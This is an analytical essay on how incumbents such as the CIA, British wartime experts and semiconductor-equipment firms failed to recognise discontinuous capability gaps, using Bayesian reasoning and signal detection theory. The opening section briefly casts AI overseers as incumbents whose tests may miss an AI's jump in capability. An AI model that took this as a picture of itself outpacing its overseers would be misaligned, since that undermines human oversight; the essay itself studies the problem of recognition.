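# Why incumbents fail to recognize a discontinuous capability gap until it is too late

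## What a discontinuous capability gap is, and where recognition can fail

Established states, armies and firms have often misjudged how strong a rival had become, and some kept doing so until they could do little about it. One example is the American estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris from the explosion on its filters. On 20 September, while American laboratories were studying the samples, CIA analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later. Burr (2009) assembled the declassified records of the episode.

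The CIA misjudged how long the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would last, even though the government already had relevant evidence. The Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States, which was the incumbent, the party that holds the established position and must judge a newcomer. People who oversee an AI system can also be incumbents. A capability gap is a difference in what two parties can do that is large enough to decide the outcome between them. A discontinuity is a jump in performance well beyond what the previous trend predicted. The frame of evaluation is the set of categories, measures, tests and beliefs about what is possible that an incumbent uses to judge capability. In 1949 the CIA's frame was largely prewar surveys of Soviet uranium and the timetable of America's own bomb project. A written test can also be a frame, and it can't measure further gains once an AI system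 answers every question correctly.

### Measuring a jump

The usual way of putting a number on a discontinuity comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by researchers who wanted to know whether AI was likely to advance by jumps. They express the size of a jump in years:

years of discontinuity = (new result − value the old trend predicted) ÷ old yearly rate of progress

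Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been 2 units a year. On that trend, today's record would be 610. A result of 800 is 190 units above that, or 95 years of progress at the old rate.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, are a real example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* shows the record rising from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin, about 57.6 kelvin above the trend, which is equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Accepted theory had appeared to set a ceiling near 30 kelvin, and the 1986 material had already broken it, although that record was only 26 years ahead of the trend. Judged by temperature alone, 1986 was the lesser event, but anyone following the theory would have known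 a year before the larger jump that the old limit no longer held. After the jump the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, so forecasts that returned to the old rate would have been wrong by more each year.

Across 38 trends in about 21 areas, AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to more than a hundred years. Many were in trends too sparse or irregular to extrapolate with confidence. When the researchers kept only clear departures from a well-formed trend, 14 jumps of more than a hundred years remained. Ten events produced these jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

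Those figures overstate how common jumps are, because of how the group searched. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it gathered about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, private conversations and a bounty, searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, and pursued the candidates for which it could find data. It treats its own rate as a loose upper bound. Grace (2020) expected more work to change many small figures but not the broad outline. The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, classifies 12 as having had a big discontinuity, and offers a guess that about 4 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That is one person's reading of encyclopedia entries, so it deserves little weight, but both exercises suggest that large jumps are uncommon, though not so rare that an incumbent can plan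 as if they never happen.

Whether a new capability looks discontinuous depends on which quantity is plotted and which curve is used to extend the past trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump in energy released per kilogram at about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. It shows no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, even excluding development costs, compared with roughly $10,500 for TNT. A war ministry that tracked only the price of explosive power would have seen no reason to worry. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola that fits the warships of the period.

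A decisive capability gap can open through small steps, and a discontinuity does not always open one. The German gun that shelled Paris in 1918, for example, threw its projectiles 42 kilometres up, 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude, but Germany still lost the war that year.

### Sudden for whom?

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate in the speed of crossing that ocean. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but that progress could not show up in records of Atlantic crossings until a plane could fly the whole way. Sixteen years of it then appeared at once. People who followed aviation would have been much less surprised than people who followed only ocean liners.

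A jump in a technology is different from a jump in what an observer knows about it. AI Impacts researchers warn that continuous progress can look discontinuous when records are missing, and an incumbent lacks records if it rarely checks or if a rival keeps it out. For example, a capability that doubles every year grows 32-fold between two inspections five years apart. An inspector who expected equal yearly additions will report a leap, though the project's engineers never saw one.

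DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese AI model released in 2025, shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper. Publications, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress of Chinese laboratories as it happened. In the paper's account, the policymakers talked too little with the people who followed this evidence, and they assumed that a country cut off from the best chips could not compensate with better software.

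A commenter on the essay about the 50 technologies argues that almost any development can look continuous with enough archives and hindsight. The commenter thinks a better question is whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. That objection is right for the study of recognition, but the smoothness of the underlying curve still matters because it determines whether a better-placed observer could have seen the gap coming.

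### What the incumbent did not expect

The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a report on the US Army's research programmes, treats surprise as a mismatch between expectation and experience. It uses the Defense Intelligence Agency's four types of technological surprise. One is a breakthrough, such as the stealth aircraft that American engineers developed to defeat Soviet radar. Another is the revelation of secret work, such as the machine the British used to break the German Enigma cipher. In the third type, a rival advances a known technology faster than expected; the report's example is British radar in 1940, and the Soviet bomb also fits. The last is a new use of familiar means, as when Germany defeated France with tanks massed in armoured divisions. Cancian's *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* (2018) notes that France had more and better tanks, so a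 simple count would have favoured France.

Besides a technology's emergence, timing and unforeseen uses, Langan Riekhof and Lin count unexpectedly fast adoption, side effects that appear decades later, and the compounding of several technologies as sources of surprise. They call a surprise strategic when it overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and requires a major response, and they concede that this leaves some of the classification to policymakers' discretion. That discretion makes the definition awkward here, because an incumbent that dismisses a decisive gap has failed to recognize it, whether or not it ever responds.

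Failures of recognition also differ in what the incumbent believed beforehand. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, uses Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise. In a situational surprise, the victim knew of the threat but thought it improbable at that time or in those circumstances, as Israel did before the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973. In a fundamental surprise, the victim had never considered the event possible. Recovery then takes much longer, because the victim also lacks the linguists, sources and background knowledge to make sense of what has happened.

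Bar's technological example is Japan in 1945, whose leaders knew of the science behind the atomic bomb but judged a working weapon infeasible. This doesn't fit his definition well, because they had considered the possibility and rejected it. But it shows that a frame of evaluation can exclude something its holders have heard of and discussed. Incumbents also differ in what they consider unthinkable. Before September 2001, American intelligence had no requirement covering the use of hijacked airliners as weapons, while Israel had a code name for that scenario and held exercises for it.

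### Four points of failure

An incumbent can fail to recognize a gap because it does not collect the evidence, misinterprets it, does not get it to the people who decide, or gets it to them too late to act on. The Soviet bomb illustrates most of these failures. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reconstructs the evidence the analysts had.

Intelligence collection was poor. The Soviet interior ministry ran the weapons sites, which were deep inside the country, and by March 1948, according to CIA field reports, no useful scientific information was coming out. Analysts had no direct evidence of the uranium deposits that the Soviets were mining in the Urals. Such gaps in intelligence tend to persist because, as Bar explains, an intelligence service asks about the threats it already has in mind, and the information it gets back reinforces its original view.

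Some evidence did arrive in January 1947, when reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, showed that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such amounts, had no plausible use except in extracting uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers later showed that three rail cars of it went to a Soviet uranium plant. The monthly shipments implied that the Soviets were making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Prewar geological surveys implied that they had nowhere near enough ore for that, and the analysts believed the surveys. Steury suggests that people trained in science may have distrusted the softer reports of secret agents; Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist of the time, blamed hubris. Burr writes that the estimates office failed to consider such information. But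 in its June 1947 summary, which Steury quotes, the office mentioned the calcium and explained it away, so in this case it misinterpreted the evidence rather than overlooking it.

The CIA's paper of 20 September 1949 is a clearer case of evidence not reaching the people who needed it. The technical director of the Air Force's detection unit had written up the radioactive samples a day earlier, but the CIA's estimators were out of touch with scientific intelligence and repeated the old forecast. Two of the four conditions that Langan Riekhof and Lin find behind past surprises can keep evidence from being passed on or heeded: barriers between agencies, and leaders too busy with current events to attend to an unlikely one. The other two, deception by the rival and the assumption that a thing cannot happen, interfere earlier, when evidence is collected and interpreted.

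An incumbent can act too late even when it suspected a gap. According to Cancian, surprise is rarely absolute, and the victim usually had some inkling but could not decide, or acted too late for effective countermeasures. Great powers also tend to have time to recover from each other's technological surprises. Japan's Zero fighter dominated the air for about a year before the Allies found better tactics and aircraft, and Cancian considers nuclear weapons the only technology decisive in itself. Even so, the United States had time to respond to the Soviet bomb in 1949, because it learned of the bomb within weeks and the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951.

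An incumbent can also see a gap and still choose badly. During the Second World War, German scientists understood that strips of metal dropped from aircraft, known as chaff, would blind radar, and they had tested something similar. Their superiors stopped the programme for fear that the British would learn of it and develop a countermeasure of their own. The British then used chaff against Germany. The Germans had read the evidence correctly but made a poor decision about how to act on it, although the National Academies committee classifies the episode as a surprise. The distinction matters for assigning blame because, as Langan Riekhof and Lin observe, policymakers can use talk of failed warning to deflect attention from their own inaction.

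### Hindsight and the fair test

Steury remarks that in retrospect it "seems incredible" that the analysts could have discounted the calcium. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an event was once its outcome is known. People who know the outcome also know which reports mattered, and they overlook the rest. The debris of August 1949 set off the 112th alert of the American detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

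An incumbent should be judged by what it could have inferred from the evidence it had at the time. By that standard, the CIA's analysts can be excused for not knowing how far Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs was arrested only months after the Soviet test. Their treatment of the calcium evidence cannot be excused. Two measures of Soviet uranium disagreed badly, which should have led the analysts to widen their range of dates. Instead, they narrowed it toward the later end. In 1946 they had estimated that the Soviets would have a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, sent to Truman in July 1948, called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most probable. Yet their own worst case of June 1947, which assumed that the Soviets would work at the American pace, had been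 January 1950, about four months after the actual test. They had enough evidence to treat a bomb around the turn of 1950 as a serious possibility, though not enough to predict one.

Applying the test also requires the forecast's original wording. In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was one of "a few months", which is roughly true of the earliest date in the estimates. The committee's chairman read out the most probable date, which was wrong by almost four years. Langan Riekhof and Lin, citing the 1948 estimate, put the error at five years or more.

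## Why a new capability is read as a variant of the old one

The CIA's analysts interpreted the Bitterfeld calcium to fit what they already believed about Soviet uranium. Most people treat odd reports this way, and they are usually right to, because most have an ordinary explanation. The puzzle is why incumbents keep the ordinary explanation long after the evidence favors another. Probability theory gives a standard for judging when the evidence has reached that point.

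### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a hypothesis H is true once some evidence E has arrived:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

The prior, P(H), is the probability the reasoner gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Suppose an army thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its rival has built a new kind of weapon. Three reports of the weapon then arrive. Each has a probability of 0.9 if the weapon exists and 0.05 if it does not, since agents make mistakes and rivals plant stories. For the first report, Bayes' rule divides 0.0009 by 0.05085, which raises the army's belief to about 2%. That becomes the prior for the second report, which raises belief to 24%, and the third raises it to 85%.

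The calculation is shorter in odds, which start at 1 to 999. Each report multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so after three reports they are nearly 6 to 1 in favour. An outsider would see this army dismiss the first report, hesitate at the second and seem to change its mind suddenly at the third, although it had followed the same rule throughout.

The calculation holds only if the reports are independent. Three agents repeating one rumour count as one report, and belief should stay near 2%. The 0.05 is also a judgement, and an analyst who can think of an innocent explanation for each report will set it higher. If the analyst sets it at 0.5, each report multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Three reports then leave belief at about 0.6%, and the army needs fifteen to pass 85%. Each step looks reasonable, but the analyst deals with the oddities one at a time and never has to account for all of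 them together.

Evidence cannot change a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Few people would assign zero probability to a hypothesis they had considered, but failing to consider it has the same effect.

### When the truth is not on the list

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to a Bayesian reasoner whose list of hypotheses excludes the truth. Under fairly general conditions, as independent observations accumulate, the reasoner's belief settles on whichever listed hypothesis is closest to the truth. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse, on average, a hypothesis predicts events than the truth would. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x, and q(x) is the probability the hypothesis gives it, the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of p(x) × log[p(x) ÷ q(x)].

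In a hypothetical series of contests, a newcomer has a 95% chance of beating an incumbent each time. The incumbent considers only two possibilities, that the newcomer's chance is 50% or that it is 70%, and thinks them equally likely. The newcomer wins nineteen of the first twenty contests. Each win multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 1.4, and the one loss multiplies them by 0.6, so the incumbent ends up 99.7% sure that the chance is 70%. Further contests will make it surer still. But if the chance were 70%, the newcomer would win nineteen or more of twenty contests less than 1% of the time.

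The incumbent has applied the rule correctly, but the rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another. A hypothesis can therefore look almost certain even if it predicts the evidence poorly, as long as the others do much worse. How well it predicts the evidence has to be checked separately, and a person who is already 99.7% sure seldom does this.

An incumbent can add "something nobody has thought of" to its list of hypotheses, but that entry is hard to use. Updating its probability requires knowing how likely each report would be if the entry were true, and an unspecified hypothesis gives no way to work that out. In practice, somebody usually has to come up with the specific missing idea. Berk's theorem concerns the long run, with many observations of the same kind, whereas a real incumbent may have only a handful of mixed reports and can add to its list at any time. The theorem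 shows only that more evidence won't correct an incumbent that leaves its list unchanged.

### Black hearts and red spades

Expectations affect what people see as well as how they judge it afterwards. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each in a tachistoscope, which displays an image for a precisely timed instant. Between one and four of the five cards had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times at 10 milliseconds, three times at 30, and so on up to one second, stopping once the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

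On average, the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize an altered one. They had recognized every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognize about 10% of the altered ones at one second, the longest exposure.

The students' mistakes are more informative than their recognition times. All but one of the students at some point mistook an altered card for an ordinary one, often confidently, calling a red six of spades the six of spades or the six of hearts, for example. Half of them compromised on the red spades and clubs, describing them as purple, brown, or black in red light. In six cases, a student kept giving the wrong kind of answer for more than fifty exposures and never identified the card. Six students noticed that the symbols pointed the wrong way while still naming the wrong suit. This was a real clue, since hearts and spades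 point in opposite directions on a card, but two of the six never worked out why the symbols looked wrong.

Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing the unexpected. The slower recognition times don't require that explanation, because someone who had handled thousands of ordinary cards and reasoned by Bayes' rule would also be slow to report a black heart. It is harder to reconcile the rule with a student repeating the same mistake many times, since each longer exposure provided more evidence. According to FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, Horner and Tung repeated the experiment in 2011 with mixed results, which they judged "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". The original experiment is decent evidence that expectation delays recognition, but much weaker evidence that people resist seeing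 the unexpected.

### The rocket that seemed to weigh sixty tons

The experts in the British dispute over the German V-2 had months to think, and they too interpreted an unfamiliar weapon as something closer to what they knew. The V-2 was 46 feet long, weighed nearly 13 tons with its fuel, and carried a one-ton warhead about 200 miles. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen and took off under its own power from a simple platform. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, traces how officials in London tried to work out what the weapon was in 1943.

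British rocket researchers had worked since the mid-1930s with cordite, a solid propellant. Hermann Oberth had published a treatise on liquid-fuel rockets in Germany in 1923, and the American Robert Goddard had launched a rocket on petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926. But few people in Britain had taken much interest, and most of the experts the government consulted assumed that a German rocket would use cordite. In April 1943 a paper for the Chiefs of Staff described a German rocket 95 feet long that would be fired from a projector, a launching structure about a hundred yards long. Those figures appear to have been based on solid fuel, but the paper did not mention this assumption, so its readers had no occasion to question it.

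There was good evidence that some sort of rocket existed. Agents had been reporting trials on the Baltic coast since late 1942, and soon linked them to an experimental station at Peenemünde. In 1939 an anonymous letter to the British naval attaché in Oslo had led to a report that mentioned rockets and named the same place, though sceptics had thought it contained too much information to be genuine. A captured senior German officer let something slip. In June 1943 reconnaissance photographs of Peenemünde showed objects that looked about 38 feet long and seven feet across.

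A cylinder of that size holds about 41 cubic metres and would weigh about 66 tonnes if filled with cordite, at roughly 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre. The official estimates in June ran from 60 to 100 tons, with up to eight tons of explosive. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, was sure the rocket was real, but his section made much the same mistake. Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (26 June 1943) gives a weight of 40 to 80 tons.

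Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the story absurd. At the Defence Committee meeting on 29 June, he argued that the Germans were unlikely to put effort into anything so unwieldy. He suspected a hoax to cover some other weapon, possibly a flying bomb, and took the lack of camouflage on the objects at Peenemünde as a sign of it. Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the inquiry, replied that the Germans would not stage a hoax likely to get one of their most valuable stations bombed. Jones sided with Sandys. He thought the case for the rocket was rather stronger than his 1940 case for the radio beams that guided German bombers, the work that had made his reputation.

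Accounts differ over what Cherwell thought was impossible. According to Hunt's *Lost In Space*, a study by an RAF officer, he was convinced that no single-stage liquid-fuelled rocket could fly 150 to 200 miles. According to the official history, he was still calling the rocket "a mare's nest" in October, but he assumed it weighed about sixty tons. If Hunt is right, Cherwell was mistaken about the engineering. In the official history's account, he had a fair objection to a sixty-ton rocket but wrongly treated it as an objection to any rocket.

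A working example from an ally changed most experts' minds. In the late summer of 1943 Isaac Lubbock, a fuel engineer with an oil company, visited the United States, where researchers showed him a liquid fuel of nitric acid and aniline. They also told him how a pump could replace the heavy bottles of compressed air used to force such liquids into the combustion chamber. Within days of his return he had sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket with the outside dimensions of the objects at Peenemünde. Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee then agreed that a single-stage rocket of that size could carry between one and five tons for 200 miles. The eleventh, Alwyn Crow, director of projectile development at the Ministry of Supply, rejected those figures, though he accepted that a multi-stage rocket built with familiar British methods might reach 130 miles.

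The experts had moved to the nearest hypothesis on their list, a liquid-fuelled rocket of about the right size but five times the right weight. Scientists at a meeting in November still thought a rocket of 60 to 70 tons was possible, and they insisted that anything so heavy must need a mortar or a first stage to get it moving. The objects in the photographs had wide fins, which would hardly have fitted in a mortar, and there was little evidence of a second stage. Most of the experts settled on a mortar anyway, and intelligence officers spent months looking for one.

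Physical remains settled the question in 1944. On 13 June a test rocket came down in Sweden, and two British officers who inspected the wreck found hints of liquid oxygen. Polish agents collected fragments from a German test range and brought some to London. In Normandy, prisoners and captured documents revealed that the launching sites were small platforms set into a road. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history, shows that in mid-July Jones still put the warhead at three to seven tons, based on craters. When he and his colleagues reexamined the evidence on the assumption that the rocket burned liquid oxygen, most of the contradictions disappeared. On 10 August he reported a total weight of about twelve tons and a warhead of about one. Some of those who had made the earlier estimates disputed this until engineers rebuilt the Swedish wreck.

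In 1943 a prisoner told his interrogators that the German rocket's fuel was pure alcohol. He was right about the alcohol, but at the time nobody had a reason to believe him over other prisoners, at least one of whom had plainly far-fetched ideas. The CIA's *Review The Mares Nest* classes the V-weapons among intelligence problems in which the enemy has succeeded at something that one's own experts have failed at or never tried. The prejudice to overcome in such cases is that "as we have not done something, it is impossible or foolish".

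The same mistaken estimate of the rocket's weight that helped Cherwell dismiss it led others to exaggerate its danger. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that one ten-ton warhead might kill 600 people, and that one landing in London every hour for a month might in theory kill 108,000. The first V-2 to hit London, on 8 September 1944, killed three people.

### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

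The V-2 had an unfamiliar engine, but a rival's product can be harder to recognize as new when the incumbent already makes every part of it. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied this problem among makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a circuit. They gathered research costs and sales for every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people, including senior designers and marketing executives. The interviewees then checked the study's histories for accuracy.

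Henderson and Clark distinguish component knowledge, which is how each part of a product works, from architectural knowledge, which is how the parts fit together and affect one another. A maker of ceiling fans knows about blades and motors. A portable fan uses both, but in a small housing on the floor they interact in ways the maker would not have seen in ceiling fans. An architectural innovation keeps the core ideas behind the parts but changes how the parts are linked.

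Once an industry agrees on a basic design, its engineers stop thinking about architecture, because it no longer changes. Their knowledge of it becomes part of their habits, such as whom they talk to, which problems they check first and what they ignore. For example, the designers of a fan's controls learn that they need to know the motor's torque but never its materials, so they stop asking about materials. People can rely on such knowledge without being able to state it. When one car maker used its usual methods to design an engine hood in a new, thinner steel, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers then realized that they did not know why those methods had worked with the old steel.

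In 1973, Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer and can damage both. That year it introduced the first contact aligner that could also hold the mask a small distance from the wafer, a technique called proximity alignment. Customers rarely used the feature. Kasper had treated it as a routine extension of the product line and slightly modified its old mechanism for setting the gap. In a contact aligner, that mechanism only has to separate the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up, but in a proximity aligner it has to hold the mask at exactly the right height, and exactly parallel to the wafer, during exposure. Whether it can do this depends as much on the rest of the machine as on the mechanism's own design.

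When customers complained that the gap was inaccurate, Kasper blamed distortions from the customers' wafer processing, which it believed had caused most of the problems with its contact aligners. When Canon introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, a team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria the firm used for its own aligners and called it "merely a copy". The engineers could see every part of the machine, but their criteria did not cover what made it better, because that had never mattered on a contact aligner. Canon took 67% of proximity aligner sales, against Kasper's 8%, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

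Henderson and Clark found four such changes of architecture, and in each the leading firm failed to make the transition. Perkin-Elmer led in scanners, a later generation. Its engineers correctly forecast how the individual parts of both scanners and rival "steppers" would improve, but missed how those improvements would combine to favour the stepper. GCA, which took the lead with the stepper, called Nikon's improved version a copy of GCA's. According to *When innovations threaten the organizational model* (Gans, 2016), newcomers took on average more than half the market in the first year of each change, while an incumbent that was first with a new architecture gained only 7%.

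These four episodes come from one industry and are partly reconstructed from the memories of people who knew the outcome. Critics also fault theories of innovation for choosing cases with hindsight. Kasper had other problems, including automatic alignment, manufacturing and rapid changes of management. GCA eventually recognized the threat from Nikon and still could not build a competitive machine, so a failure of recognition does not fully explain what happened to it. The "copy" verdicts are stronger evidence than the market shares because they show what two incumbents concluded after examining a rival's product.

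Canon survived the later changes. Gans credits its closely knit teams, whose members had worked across several generations of the technology and so had reason to keep thinking about how the parts fit together. Henderson and Clark's sales figures show Canon's share falling to 21% of scanners and 9% of first-generation steppers, contrary to Gans's claim that Canon maintained its market share.

### What caution costs

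Cherwell had good reason to be skeptical. The intelligence reaching London in 1943 included reports of a test launch in South America and a rocket fired from a ship. One prisoner, a tank expert whose information on other subjects had been reliable, described a rocket of 120 tons with a range of up to 1,800 kilometres. Anyone who believed such stories would have been wrong nearly every time. In the example of the new weapon, with its prior of 0.1%, an army that considers a thousand such weapons can expect one to be real and about fifty of the others to produce a first report. Dismissing the first report is therefore right about 98% of the time.

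Strong evidence can overcome a low prior faster than one might expect. Suppose the army had started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand. It would need five independent reports, rather than three, to think the weapon more likely than not. If its analysts can explain each report away, so that every one multiplies the odds by only 1.8, the lower prior adds twelve reports instead of two, raising the number needed from twelve to 24. The objection that conservative priors are usually right is therefore correct, but it justifies only the low starting point, not the habit of discounting the evidence that follows.

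Recognizing a new capability slowly is also dangerous. British investigators received their first agent's report on the rocket in December 1942 but didn't have its correct weight until August 1944, four weeks before rockets began to fall on London. They had that much time only because bombing and rockets that kept breaking up in the air delayed the German programme. German planners had hoped to open the bombardment around the end of 1943, when the experts in London were still debating mortars.

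A low prior does most harm when someone attaches it to the wrong claim. It was reasonable to doubt that Germany had a sixty-ton rocket. But it had to be at least as probable that Germany had a long-range rocket of some weight, since a sixty-ton rocket was only one possibility. Better evidence against a sixty-ton rocket should have shifted belief toward lighter rockets at least as much as toward no rocket.

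A prior that is right about one kind of case can also mislead when applied to another. Blaming the processing had served Kasper well with contact aligners, and the company had no clear sign that this habit had stopped being a good guide. In Bruner and Postman's experiment, students recognized altered cards faster after seeing other altered cards. Those who saw an altered card first needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it, and those who had seen only normal cards beforehand needed 420. After two or three altered cards, students needed 84. Some of that improvement may have come from practice with the apparatus, which the design could not separate out, but practice on normal cards had brought no such gain. An incumbent may have long experience, but if it has never met a new kind of rival, it has had no comparable training.

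It can be reasonable to take precautions against a threat before believing in it, because a precaution can be justified at a much lower probability than belief. Sandys thought it more urgent to establish that the rocket existed, and to hinder it, than to learn exactly what it was. The RAF sent 597 aircraft to bomb Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943, while Cherwell was unpersuaded and the estimate of the rocket's weight was still wrong by a factor of five.

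## Why true warnings are lost among false ones

An incumbent that has thought of the right hypothesis must still decide how much evidence it needs before acting. Britain was right to bomb Peenemünde before its experts understood the rocket, but an air force that bombed every site an agent mentioned would soon lose more aircraft than it could replace. Signal detection theory deals with such decisions. Engineers developed it for radar, where an operator had to judge whether a faint blip was an aircraft or interference, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s.

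When a threat is real, raising the alarm is a hit and staying silent is a miss. When there is no threat, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is correct. An observer sees only evidence of varying strength, and raises the alarm once it is stronger than a chosen level, called the decision threshold.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of the suspected threats an intelligence service looks into are real, and its analysts raise the alarm for 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 suspected threats, the 100 real ones lead to 80 alarms and the other 9,900 lead to 990. Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms, or about 7.5%, are true.

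These analysts are good at their work, since an alarm from them multiplies the odds of a threat by eight. Most of their alarms are false because real threats are so rare. They could change the proportion by moving the threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve when there is a threat and another of the same width when there is none. The distance between the two peaks, here about 2.1 standard deviations, measures how well the analysts can tell the cases apart. With that distance fixed, their choices include these:

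| Threshold | Real threats caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 53 | 198 | 21% |
| As above | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Lenient | 95 | 2,970 | 3% |

A service can reduce missed threats and false alarms at the same time only by getting better evidence or analysing it better, which makes true warnings easier to tell from false ones. Otherwise, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

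The best place for the threshold depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. An alarm is worth raising when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. With Bayes' rule, that condition becomes:

raise the alarm if likelihood ratio > odds against the event × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

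At a base rate of 1%, the odds against a threat are 99 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, an alarm is justified only when the evidence is at least 99 times as probable under the threat as without it. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.99, or about 1, so any evidence that favours the threat at all justifies an alarm. The analysts in the example would then catch about 86 of the 100 real threats and raise about 1,430 false alarms. About 94% of their alarms would be false, but no other threshold would do less harm overall, so a long run of false alarms does not prove that the people raising them are doing badly.

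Missing a threat does only as much harm as a warning could have averted, which is none if the victim could not have acted on it. The harm from a false alarm also varies, because each one makes leaders less willing to heed the next warning.

### Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) brought the language of signals and noise into the study of intelligence. American officials had evidence that Japan might attack Pearl Harbor. Other evidence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had lowered their guard, according to the summary of her argument in History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. They also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. The relevant reports stood out only after the attack of 7 December 1941.

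The Japanese fleet kept radio silence on its way to Hawaii, and American analysts assumed that the carriers were in home waters. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) reconstruct the problem as a Bayesian model in which an analyst must choose between alerting a decision maker now and waiting to learn more. They conclude that the silence carried considerable information. Each possible attack was fairly improbable, but the consequences were grave enough that such a calculation could have helped the people in charge. However, Blum and Paté-Cornell chose a silence that they already knew had preceded an attack. The carriers had also gone silent earlier in 1941 without attacking anyone.

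The economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted on the business site SKMurphy, describes people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. That standard is odd because, under the formula, waiting until one is 95% certain makes sense only if a false alarm does nineteen times as much harm as a miss.

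Noise does not fully explain the failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor, because some signals probably never reached anyone who could interpret them. According to Bar, American signals intelligence had a single Japanese linguist until 1937 and only a handful before the war.

### Can reform prevent such failures?

The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reforms cannot reliably prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, and reforms decay after the disaster that prompted them. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so he sees no clear line between intelligence failures and policy failures. Reforms also bring new problems, because a rule against one mistake can encourage the opposite one. Before the 1973 war in the Middle East, officials mistakenly trusted finished analysis over the warning signs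 that contradicted it. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, they relied too much on the latest raw reports.

Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war, and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. His forecasts were correct in about 96% of those years, but he missed both world wars.

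A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because an attacker may cancel the attack after finding that its victim is ready. Some apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct, and nobody can count them without access to the attacker's plans.

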